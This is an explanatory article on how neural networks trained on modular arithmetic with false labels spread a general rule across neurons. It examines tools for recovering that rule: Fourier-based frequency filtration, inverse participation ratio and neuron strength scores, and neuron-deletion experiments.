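# How neural networks spread general rules across many neurons, and tools for extracting them

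## What it means for a network's knowledge to be spread across neurons

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, or neurons. A training program adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the function gives the desired answers on a set of examples. Large networks can fit every example, including those with wrong answers, and still answer new cases correctly. Such a network has both memorised arbitrary facts and learned a general rule, using the same set of weights.

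Several kinds of study suggest that many neurons carry the rule together, and that the same neurons also hold memorised material. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026), Liu and Lu trained networks on arithmetic with false answers mixed in, and found that picking out the best neurons recovered only part of the rule. They describe the rule as "diffusely encoded across the network", which could mean at least three things, each requiring a different kind of tool.

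### Inside a two-layer network

Liu and Lu's networks take two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and P − 1, and return a score for every possible answer. The highest score counts as the network's answer. Between input and output stands a single row of neurons. Each neuron m has three lists of P weights: u for the first number, v for the second, and w for the answers. The whole network is a sum over neurons:

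f(a, b) = Σₘ wₘ · φ(uₘ[a] + vₘ[b]) + μ

For a given input, the neuron adds entry a of u to entry b of v and applies a fixed activation function φ to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies the list w by the result, which gives its contribution to the score of every answer. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions plus a constant list μ.

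Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's answer matches the label, the answer supplied with the example. Test accuracy is the same share measured on examples that researchers kept out of training. High training accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule, because the network may have memorised individual examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters (weights and constants) to fit every training example, including any with false labels.

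To force memorisation, experimenters add label noise, which means randomly replacing some training answers with others. The noise ratio is the share of training examples with replaced answers. No rule predicts the replaced answers, so a network that reproduces them has memorised them.

### Fitting labels that no rule explains

The historical starting point is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They randomly assigned a class to every training image in CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes. An image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and got 85.75% of the test images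 right. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network reproduced 95.20% of a million random labels.

Network size and training method were the same in both CIFAR10 runs, so neither can explain the gap in test accuracy between 9.78% and 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the functions that training effectively reaches, yet they generalise on natural data. The usual safeguards against memorisation do not explain this generalisation either. Adding weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) and randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network already generalised without them. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorisation, although AlexNet, an older architecture, failed to fit the random labels when trained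 with it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. The construction is close to a lookup table. It uses d weights to project all the examples onto one line, and gives each example its own neuron, with a threshold just below that example's position on the line. Each example switches on exactly one more neuron than the one before it on the line, and that neuron's outgoing weight can correct the output for that example without changing it for earlier ones. The n thresholds and n outgoing weights make up the other 2n parameters.

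The same experimenters then randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but as noise increased, test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate noise levels, the networks had therefore memorised the random labels while still learning some of the remaining signal. Accuracy alone cannot show whether memorising and learning the signal depend on separate neurons.

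### Bigger networks and longer training

In textbook statistics, test error falls as a model grows, reaches a low point, and rises again as the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the error can then fall a second time, a pattern they named double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits every training example. For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, this was about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model of that size has just enough freedom to fit the sample, so noise in the data can distort the fit. Far beyond that size, many settings fit equally well, and training may select a smoother one. *Deep Learning is Not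 So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades before Belkin and colleagues and reproduces it in a linear model, so it also occurs outside deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory is still missing.

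Modular addition is a better test than image recognition of whether a network has learned a rule or memorised examples, because a network could recognise a new picture of a cat by its resemblance to old ones. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed number P, as hours do on a clock: when P is 12, 9 + 5 = 2. The complete addition table has P × P entries, which is 25 for P = 5 and 12,769 for P = 113, the value Liu and Lu mostly use. An experimenter trains the network on some of the entries and tests it on the rest. Each number enters as a bare symbol, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3.

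Grokking is a sudden rise in accuracy on held-out data long after a network has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it on tables like these. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but the network generalised very little until 100,000 steps, and accuracy on the held-out half became near-perfect only close to a million. Grokking does not always happen. On one cubic operation, the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table to train on. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression too, so the delay alone is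 not evidence of how neurons share a rule.

### Lists of numbers as sums of waves

A rule for modular addition has a recognisable form in the weights, and the discrete Fourier transform is the instrument for seeing it. The transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take the list 3.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. It is the sum of

- a constant: 1, 1, 1, 1
- a slow wave, one cycle over the four places: 2, 0, −2, 0
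- a fast wave, two cycles: 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5

A list of P numbers, where P is odd, can be rewritten as the sum of one constant and (P − 1)/2 waves, each with its own height and starting point, or phase. The constant, heights and phases total P numbers, and the rewriting loses no information. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over the list. A list of weights may look disordered even when it consists mostly of one tall wave plus many small ones.

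Waves suit clock arithmetic because both repeat. If each number is given an angle, with 72 degrees per step for P = 5, then 2 sits at 144 degrees and 4 at 288. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, the position of 1. Adding the angles therefore gives the same answer as adding the numbers on the clock. Power and colleagues saw traces of this in their networks, whose output weights for modular addition tended to lie on circles or cylinders when plotted.

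### Copies, parts and mixtures

Suppose a toy network with three neurons must compute 2 + 4 modulo 5. Each neuron gives a score to each possible answer from 0 to 4, and the network picks the answer with the highest total. The correct answer is 1. In the last row of the table, the training set gave this sum the false label 3.

| Arrangement | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
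| Copies | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Parts | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 3, 6, 3, 0, 3 | 1 |
| Mixture | 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 9, 0 | 3 |

If the neurons are copies, they all hold the same information, so any one of them still gives 1 after the other two are deleted. This is usually called redundancy, and it means a small sample of neurons is enough to recover the rule. Something like it occurs in Geneformer, a network trained on data from single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing two related features together did only 0.74 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and removing three did 0.59 times as much.

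With parts, no neuron gives the right answer alone. A gives 0, B gives 2 and C gives 4. Each favors a different wrong answer, but all three add a little to the right one, so their sum is correct. Some rules can be split into parts exactly. Two neurons whose activation function squares its input can multiply x by y, because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 2 and 6, the first term is 16 and the second subtracts 4, which leaves 12. Without one of the neurons, the network returns 16 or −4, and neither neuron computes a part of the multiplication that is usable by itself.

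It is easy to confuse these two cases in deletion experiments. Removing neuron C from the row of parts leaves totals of 3, 4, 3, 0, 0, so the answer is still 1, and it is lost only when a second neuron is also removed. Someone who deletes one neuron at a time and sees no harm might wrongly conclude that the network holds copies. *Shannon observables* (2025) makes the general point in terms of information theory, where redundancy means that more than one source gives the information individually, and synergy means that no single source gives it. Whether the information survives the loss of a source is a separate classification, and the two coincide only when there are exactly two sources.

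In a mixture, each neuron carries some of the rule and some memorised material. The rule's contributions to answer 1 add up to 6, as much as in the other rows, but the memorised false label adds 9 to answer 3. Deleting neurons cannot fix this, because every subset of the three gives answer 3, including neuron B alone, which has the highest proportion of rule to memory. Removing the memorised weight from each neuron does fix it, leaving 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. In a real network the proportions vary more, so selecting good neurons probably helps somewhat, but deleting a neuron also removes its share of the rule.

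The arrangements can occur together, and a network may change from one to another during training. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) tracked redundancy and synergy among groups of neurons with a quantity called O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) turns this idea into a testable hypothesis that O-information should change from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. The hypothesis is false if O-information instead drifts smoothly along with training accuracy.

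### Where the idea comes from

The word "distributed" goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted distributed representation with a local scheme, which gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed scheme, a pattern across many units represents each entity, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Learning consists of many slight changes to weights. Changes that serve a common pattern add up and unrelated ones mostly cancel, which is how they explained automatic generalisation. They trained a small network with 20 intermediate units to link 20 letter strings to meanings. Removing one of those units typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas removing a unit from a local scheme would have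 lost one word completely.

Later researchers used the term "distributed" loosely. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, follows the philosopher Tim van Gelder in distinguishing representations that merely extend over many units from those that use the same units for different contents. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) instead divides the term into composition, where independent features such as colour and shape combine to describe an object, and superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. A neural network's representations are also not necessarily distributed. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and removed its 16 hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it,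 which suggests that some units had specific functions.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) suggest in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* that distributed reasoning is perhaps the main reason trained networks are hard to turn into readable rules. They searched image networks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N neurons are active, then this neuron is active". In the final layer, rules using as few as 3 of 128 neurons were often more than 99% accurate. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. The inner layers may not contain such simple rules, or their rules may take a different form. An extraction tool would need to recover rules that are spread across many neurons, possibly the same neurons that hold memorised answers.

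## Recovering an addition rule from a network trained on wrong answers

Liu and Lu built a tool to extract the rule for modular addition from a trained network. It keeps every neuron and cleans the weights inside each one. From networks trained on examples with 80% wrong answers, it recovered an addition rule that was almost perfect on unseen sums. Whether this shows that the networks had learned to add depends partly on how much of the rule the tool contributes.

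### A training set with mostly false answers

Liu and Lu used the two-layer network described above. They randomly assigned half of the addition table for P = 113 to training, 20% to validation (comparing versions of a network) and 30% to testing. Each false training label was picked at random from the 112 wrong answers, while validation and test labels stayed correct. At a noise ratio of 80%, the training set has about 5,100 false labels and 1,280 true ones, so the network is trained on correct answers for only a tenth of the table.

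Even then, the true answer is the most common label for any given sum. Of the training pairs that add up to 5, about 20% have the label 5, while each of the other answers appears on about 0.7%. Each pair occurs only once, so a lookup table can't use this pattern, and a network can use it only if it treats pairs with the same sum alike.

The networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons. The widths were always a power of two plus one, because ReLU networks tend to generalise better on these tasks when the width is odd. Training lasted 200,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with one update per pass. By default, all runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with different seeds.

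### How width and weight decay change the outcome

Test accuracy followed the double descent pattern. The narrowest networks often gave the true answer even on examples with a false label. Wider networks, beyond the interpolation threshold, did at least as well as the narrowest on unseen sums, even though they reproduced all the false labels. Liu and Lu found this with three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), with training sets of 40%, 50% and 60% of the table, and on subtraction and multiplication. Plain gradient descent did much worse. The networks generalised noticeably under only one of the settings they tried, and test accuracy there was still low, though rising, after 200,000 epochs.

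The activation function also affected how much extra width helped. In networks that squared their input or used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, test accuracy stopped improving with width, at least below 10,000 neurons. ReLU networks benefited more from the extra width.

Stronger weight decay moves the interpolation threshold to larger widths, so a network of a given width can be above or below it, depending on the weight decay. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a follow-up that Liu and Lu co-wrote, Wang, Yao and colleagues varied weight decay at a fixed width of 2,000 neurons. They used GELU, trained on 80% of the table, and made 10% of the training labels wrong.

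| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all true and false labels; test accuracy is zero |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% on true labels, false labels and unseen sums |
| 0.0005 | Generalises well and ignores the false labels |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge |

Memorisation and the rule coexist only in the second row. The output showed no sign of the rule without weight decay, and no sign of the false labels with five times the second row's weight decay.

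Architecture can also prevent memorisation. If both inputs use the same incoming weights (u = v), the network must give the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, so it cannot fit false labels that differ between the two. Liu and Lu found that test accuracy in these networks changed irregularly with width. When they gave both orders of a pair the same false label, the network could memorise it, and wider networks did better again.

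### Why the network fits false labels first

In the first epochs, accuracy rose faster on the false labels than on the true ones, even though only the true labels follow a rule. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting chance matches between labels. In the true table, each answer appears exactly once in each row and column, so two true examples that share an input never share a label. A random label can match another label in its row or column. The two examples then reinforce each other, because adjusting the weights of the number they share helps with both.

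In a complete table with noise ratio α, a false example has on average 2(1 − 1/P) of these partners and a true example has 2α(1 − 1/P). For P = 113 and 10% noise, these averages are 1.98 and 0.20. The difference shrinks as the noise ratio rises, which fits Liu and Lu's observation that false labels had a larger lead when fewer labels were false.

Liu and Lu tested whether a three-layer network also learns false labels before true ones on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 5% of the labels false, the network matched 10.87% of the false labels and 2.86% of the true ones after one epoch. After two epochs, it matched 6.47% of the false labels and 46.29% of the true ones. They conclude that the early lead of false labels is not limited to arithmetic.

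These figures are weak evidence for that, because they are close to what a network would score if it had memorised nothing. If the false labels came evenly from the nine wrong digits, as in the arithmetic experiments, a network that is wrong on 97.14% of images would match a random false label 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch. The MNIST test also involved no extraction, so it doesn't show whether anyone can separate an image classifier's rule from what it memorised.

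### Filtering a neuron step by step

Frequency filtration starts from a known solution. For networks whose activation function squares its input, there is an exact set of weights that gets every sum right. In each neuron, all three lists are single waves with the same frequency ω:

u[i] = λ cos(2πωi/P + φₐ)

v[j] = λ cos(2πωj/P + φ_b)

w[k] = λ cos(2πωk/P + φ_c), with φₐ + φ_b = φ_c

Here λ is the height of the waves and the three φ's are their phases. No one has such a formula for ReLU networks, but trained ReLU neurons also have periodic weights. Liu and Lu therefore guessed that the strongest wave in each neuron carries the rule, and that everything else in its weights is mostly for memorisation. Their procedure goes through the neurons one at a time.

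1. Take the discrete Fourier transform of the outgoing weights: ŵ[k] = (1/√P) Σₙ w[n] · e^(−2πikn/P). Each coefficient ŵ[k] is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of frequency k, and its angle gives the phase.
2. Find the frequency whose coefficient is largest.
3. Set all other coefficients to zero and transform back. The result is a single wave, wᴳ.
4. Filter u and v in the same way, keeping the frequency chosen from w even if another one is stronger there. This gives uᴳ and vᴳ.
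5. Rebuild the network from the filtered neurons: fᴳ(a, b) = Σₘ wₘᴳ · φ(uₘᴳ[a] + vₘᴳ[b]) + μ.

A second network, the residue, uses what the filter removed: wᴿ = w − wᴳ, and likewise for u and v.

In step 3, "the largest coefficient" means a pair of coefficients. A wave of real numbers produces two coefficients of equal size, at k and at P − k, because h cos θ = (h/2)e^(iθ) + (h/2)e^(−iθ). The two terms rotate in opposite directions, and on a list of P places, k backward turns look the same as P − k forward turns. Keeping both coefficients restores the whole wave, while keeping only one and dropping the imaginary part would halve its height.

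A neuron for P = 4 is small enough to filter by hand. (With an even P, frequency P/2 is its own mirror image and has no partner, but that makes no difference here.)

| List | Trained weights | Sizes of coefficients 0 to 3 | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| v | 2.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
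| w | 2, 1, −2, 0 | 0.5, 2.06, 0.5, 2.06 | 2, 0.5, −2, −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The outgoing list w is the wave 2, 0, −2, 0 with 1 added at answer 1 to represent a memorised false label. Coefficients 1 and 3 are the strongest pair, so the filter keeps frequency 1. This reduces the weight for answer 1 from 1 to 0.5, so half of the memorised label remains.

An isolated spike in a list spreads evenly over all P coefficients, and the filter keeps two of them, so 2/P of the spike survives. That is half the spike for P = 4, but less than 2% for P = 113. The rule's wave is concentrated in those same two coefficients, so it passes through at full height. This difference makes the filter effective even on neurons that mix the rule with memorization.

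A single filtered neuron still cannot add. For 0 + 0, this neuron contributes 8, 2, −8 and −2 to the four answers, which correctly favours 0. For 0 + 1, it contributes 4, 1, −4 and −1, which again favours 0, although the answer is 1. Getting the right answer in general requires summing the contributions of many neurons with different phases and frequencies.

### What remains after filtering

Liu and Lu report near-perfect test accuracy for filtered ReLU networks trained with 80% false labels. The residue still reproduced many of the false labels and contributed little on unseen sums. Filtration also helped with subtraction, and it raised the accuracy of networks with squaring activations above a limit that extra width had not overcome. Even networks trained without false labels generally improved, especially the wide ones, so the filter removes more than the traces of label noise.

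The phases of the filtered waves are more specific evidence that the networks had learned arithmetic. In networks trained on addition, the outgoing phase was approximately the sum of the two incoming phases, as in the exact solution, and in networks trained on subtraction it was approximately their difference. The filter is the same in both cases, so the change of sign must come from training. The phases fit these relations less closely as the noise ratio rose. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the corresponding alignment in ReLU networks trained on complete, correct tables.

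Liu and Lu also ran a test that uses no Fourier transform. After training, they replaced ReLU with a different activation function and left the weights unchanged. They tried squaring and a reversed ReLU, which turns positive numbers into zero and makes negative numbers positive. Test accuracy held steady or rose, while accuracy on the false labels fell.

Writing ReLU as x/2 + |x|/2 and its reversal as −x/2 + |x|/2 helps to explain this. Summed over all neurons, the x/2 terms give scores that depend only on a plus scores that depend only on b. No such sum can reproduce the addition table, so the rule has to rely on |x|/2, which is the same in both functions. The swap changes the sign of the x/2 terms, which would disrupt any memorised answers that relied on them. Liu and Lu likewise think that ReLU networks represent the rule symmetrically and store the noise asymmetrically. The result is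 especially useful because the swap involves no choice of frequency, so it cannot have introduced any knowledge of waves.

Liu and Lu also trained a larger architecture, a Transformer, on modular addition with false labels, but the evidence from it is weaker. They kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer, which turns internal activity into scores for the answers. This filter is coarser than the one above because it keeps the same frequencies for the whole layer and leaves all earlier layers unchanged.

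| Accuracy on | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| True training labels | 100% | 98.1% |
| False training labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Unseen sums | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The two-layer networks at 80% noise gave heavily corrupted answers before filtering, but the Transformer already got most unseen sums right, so filtering only modestly improved a rule that was already visible. It also left more than a third of the false labels in place.

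### Could the filter be supplying the rule?

A method that keeps only the waves in a network's weights might build an addition rule out of any weights it is given. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) constructed networks for addition modulo 97 without any training. Each neuron got two incoming waves with random phases and an outgoing wave whose phase was the sum of those two phases. With 512 ReLU neurons, these networks got more than 99.8% of sums right. A method that imposed this relation between the phases could therefore turn random weights into a network that adds.

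Liu and Lu's filter chooses one frequency per neuron, leaves the height and phase of the three waves as training set them, and does not use the correct answers, so it does not impose the addition rule. In an untrained network, the three phases would be unrelated, so the neurons' contributions would tend to cancel and the filtered network should get about one sum in 113 right.

Liu and Lu don't report a control on untrained networks that would test that expectation. Swaroop ran one for a similar method, which reads a frequency and three phases from each trained neuron and replaces its weights with ideal waves of height 1. On networks trained with 30% false labels, this raised accuracy on unseen sums from 0.40% to 95.8%. On random weights, accuracy was about 1/97, the rate of guessing. The method also failed on networks with the activation function tanh, which scored 99.6% before extraction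 but only 0.8% after, so it does not turn every set of periodic weights into a network that adds.

The same control would be useful for the filter, because methods for explaining networks can give plausible results even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases and recommends running each method on the same architecture with randomised weights and comparing the results. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), automatic scores for how well one can explain the patterns in a language model were similar for trained and randomised models. Frequency filtration is less exposed to this problem because it is scored by the share of unseen sums that the filtered network gets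 right, not by how convincing an explanation sounds.

Random weights are also an easy control to pass. A harder one would be a network trained only on random labels, whose weights have grown large through training although there was no rule to learn. Another control would vary which frequencies are kept. In tests on addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares keeping a network's strongest frequencies with keeping the same number chosen at random, averaged over 20 draws. Networks trained by the standard method needed about 7 of their 15 frequencies, added in order of strength, to recover 95% of their full accuracy. Comparing the strongest frequency with a random one in each neuron of Liu and Lu's networks would show whether the rule is encoded in the strongest frequency or whether removing most of the frequencies helps regardless of which one is kept.

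Evidence from training does point to the strongest wave. Wang and colleagues tracked the 100 neurons whose weights were most concentrated in one frequency and found that the growth in those weights came almost entirely from the true examples.

The filter can make a faint rule look strong, though it probably does not supply the rule itself. Swaroop also applied the wave method to networks that had only just memorised a training set of true labels. These networks got none of the unseen sums right, and their weights scored about as low on periodicity as random numbers. After extraction, accuracy was 85.2%. Each of the 256 neurons held only a trace of the right phases, and the method turned each trace into a clean wave of full height. When Swaroop kept the network's learned heights and biases, accuracy dropped to 55.2%.

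Liu and Lu's filter keeps the learned heights, so it should amplify less, but it still removes everything that competes with the rule. Near-perfect accuracy after filtration therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to rebuild the rule. This is weaker than their claim that the model has learned the rule internally and that having to fit false labels suppresses it in the output. The activation swap supports that claim better because it changes no weights.

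### The two parts do not add up to the network

Liu and Lu point out that filtration does not split the network's output into a rule part and a memory part. The filtered and residual weights add up to the original weights, but their outputs do not add up to the original output, because each neuron applies its activation function to the combined input.

The neuron filtered by hand shows this for 2 + 2. Its original incoming weights add up to −2.5 and the kept weights to −4. ReLU turns both sums into zero, so neither set contributes to any answer. The removed weights add up to 1.5, which passes through ReLU and adds 0.75 to answers 1 and 3. The two parts together produce scores that the original neuron did not, so they cannot show what share of an answer came from the rule.

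The residue also contains part of the rule. Swaroop found that the incoming weights of ReLU neurons are closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to smooth waves. A square wave consists of a main wave plus weaker waves at three times its frequency, five times, and so on. These overtones are part of the rule's shape, but a filter that keeps only one frequency leaves them in the residue. Losing them makes little difference. At 30% noise, Swaroop's extraction recovered 94.3% with smooth waves and 95.8% with square incoming waves.

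### Multiplication hides the same waves

The more serious limit is that the filter requires knowing in advance what structure to look for. Liu and Lu knew from earlier mathematics that addition produces waves, and they knew in which order to read the weights. Modular multiplication shows how much this order matters.

Take P = 7 and leave out 0, since multiplying by 0 always gives 0. The powers of 3 modulo 7 run through all the other numbers:

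| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents are 4 and 5. They add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 is 6 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed. Mathematicians call the exponent a discrete logarithm, and a number like 3, whose powers give all the others, a primitive root.

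Suppose a neuron has learned a wave over the exponents, with weights 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½, which repeat every three places. Listing the same weights in the ordinary order of the numbers, from 1 to 6, gives 1, −½, −½, −½, −½, 1, which no longer repeats every three places. The Fourier transform of this second list has two frequencies instead of one. The spread is small here because only three frequencies are possible, but it grows with P.

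In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) studied a small transformer trained with true labels on multiplication modulo P = 113. Earlier researchers had reported that networks need all frequencies for this task. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons examined had more than 85% of its activity in a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3, a primitive root, 496 of them did. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied the same reordering to a learning method that is not a neural network, also found a regular pattern, and showed that any primitive root works.

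Liu and Lu write that multiplication lacks periodic patterns relevant to generalisation, but this is true only when the numbers are listed in their usual order. Their networks receive each number as a symbol with no numerical meaning, so renaming the numbers changes only the order in which a researcher lists the weights. Filtering the weights with the numbers ordered by exponent should therefore work about as well for multiplication as filtering does for addition, although Liu and Lu did not try it.

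Wang and colleagues show how to calculate the right patterns instead of guessing them. In the addition table, fixing the first number a pairs every b with the answer b + a, which shifts the whole list by a places. Waves are the patterns that keep their frequency and height under every such shift, so training can strengthen each frequency almost independently of the others. The same reasoning predicts different patterns for other operations. For XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, it predicts lists of plus and minus ones known as Hadamard patterns. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR with 64 numbers, and it developed these patterns. But the calculation requires the complete table of true answers, so it can't be used on a trained network when the operation it performs is unknown.

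## Why picking out the best neurons recovers less of the rule

Frequency filtration changes the weights inside every neuron, and it requires knowing that the rule consists of waves. A simpler approach is to delete whole neurons and leave the others unchanged. If some neurons carry the rule and others carry the memorised labels, keeping only the first group should recover the rule.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, found that picking out the best neurons worked almost perfectly. Liu and Lu tried it on networks trained with more false labels, and it recovered much less of the rule than filtration did. They inferred from this gap that the rule is spread across many neurons. Their experiments support this, but don't show how much of the rule a better way of choosing neurons could recover.

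### Scoring a neuron by its periodicity

Both studies ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to measure how localised a wave is. Gromov, in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), applied it to the weights of networks. The formula uses the Fourier coefficients ŵ[k] of a list of weights:

IPR = Σₖ |ŵ[k]|⁴ / (Σₖ |ŵ[k]|²)²

If n coefficients have the same size and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n. A single wave has two coefficients of equal size, at k and P − k, so its IPR is 1/2. A list with one spike and zeros everywhere else has P coefficients of equal size, so its IPR is 1/P, or about 0.009 for P = 113. Random weights have an IPR of about 2/P, or 0.018 for the same P.

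The highest possible IPR depends on how one counts the coefficients. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports an average of about 1/2 for networks in which each neuron handles one frequency, while *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the exact solution a score of 1, as if each mirrored pair counted once. Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPR of a neuron's three lists, whereas Liu and Lu used only the outgoing list w.

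### Deleting the irregular neurons

Doshi and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons, each of which squared its input, on addition modulo 97. They used half of the addition table for training and randomised 35% of the training labels. Without weight decay, a network reproduced the false labels and still got nearly all unseen sums right. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low.

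To see what each group did, they deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR. Accuracy on the false labels fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen sums and on true training labels stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of examples with true labels. When they started with the highest IPR instead, accuracy on unseen sums fell and the network kept reproducing the false labels.

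Even here, the two groups of neurons did not have fully separate roles. Squaring neurons produce unwanted terms alongside the useful one, and the low-IPR neurons helped cancel those terms. Deleting the low-IPR neurons therefore had two opposite effects on the test loss, which measures error using all the scores. It lowered the loss by removing memorised material, but raised it by leaving more of the unwanted terms. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on which answer scores highest.

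The groups also had opposing effects on the output. A network with moderate weight decay reproduced only some of the false labels, and deleting its high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them.

Accuracy is a coarse test of whether the deleted neurons held any of the rule. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied networks of 128 squaring neurons trained on correct labels. They broke the incoming weights down into 128 directions, which are patterns across many neurons, and deleted the weakest ones. Some time after the network had generalised, it needed about 65 directions to preserve 99% of its test accuracy, but about 122 to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. The low-IPR neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks may likewise have held some of the rule, even though the networks could answer correctly without them.

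Doshi and colleagues also varied the width from 500 to 10,000 neurons and counted how many had to remain for the network to keep generalising. The number rose with width, but less than proportionally. If the rule had occupied a compact core of fixed size, the number would have stayed constant. This result fits Gromov's explanation that a wider network has more neurons at each frequency, with different phases, so the unwanted terms cancel better. Doshi and colleagues also stress that all the generalising neurons perform the computation collectively.

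### Ranking neurons without looking for waves

IPR is useful only if the rule is periodic. Liu and Lu therefore proposed another score, neuron strength, which assumes nothing about the task:

Str = max|w| · φ(max|u| + max|v|)

It takes the largest entry of each list, ignoring signs, and calculates the largest contribution the neuron could make to any answer. The table gives both scores for three ReLU neurons with P = 4. The mixed neuron is the one filtered by hand above.

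| Neuron | u | v | w | IPR of w | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0.50 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Irregular | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Mixed | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 2.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 2, 1, −2, 0 | 0.45 | 2 × 5.5 = 11 |

For the periodic neuron, the coefficients of w have sizes 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the IPR is (16 + 16)/(4 + 4)² = 1/2. For the irregular neuron, all four have size 1, which gives 4/4² = 1/4.

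IPR depends on the shape of a neuron's weights, and strength depends on their size. Doubling every weight of the irregular neuron would raise its strength from 4 to 16 and leave its IPR at 0.25. The two scores still agree closely in networks trained on addition or subtraction, because the large neurons are usually the periodic ones. Swaroop found that periodic neurons had larger outgoing weights at every noise level. Wang and colleagues saw how this happens. Weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, and the few that grew had their weights concentrated in one frequency.

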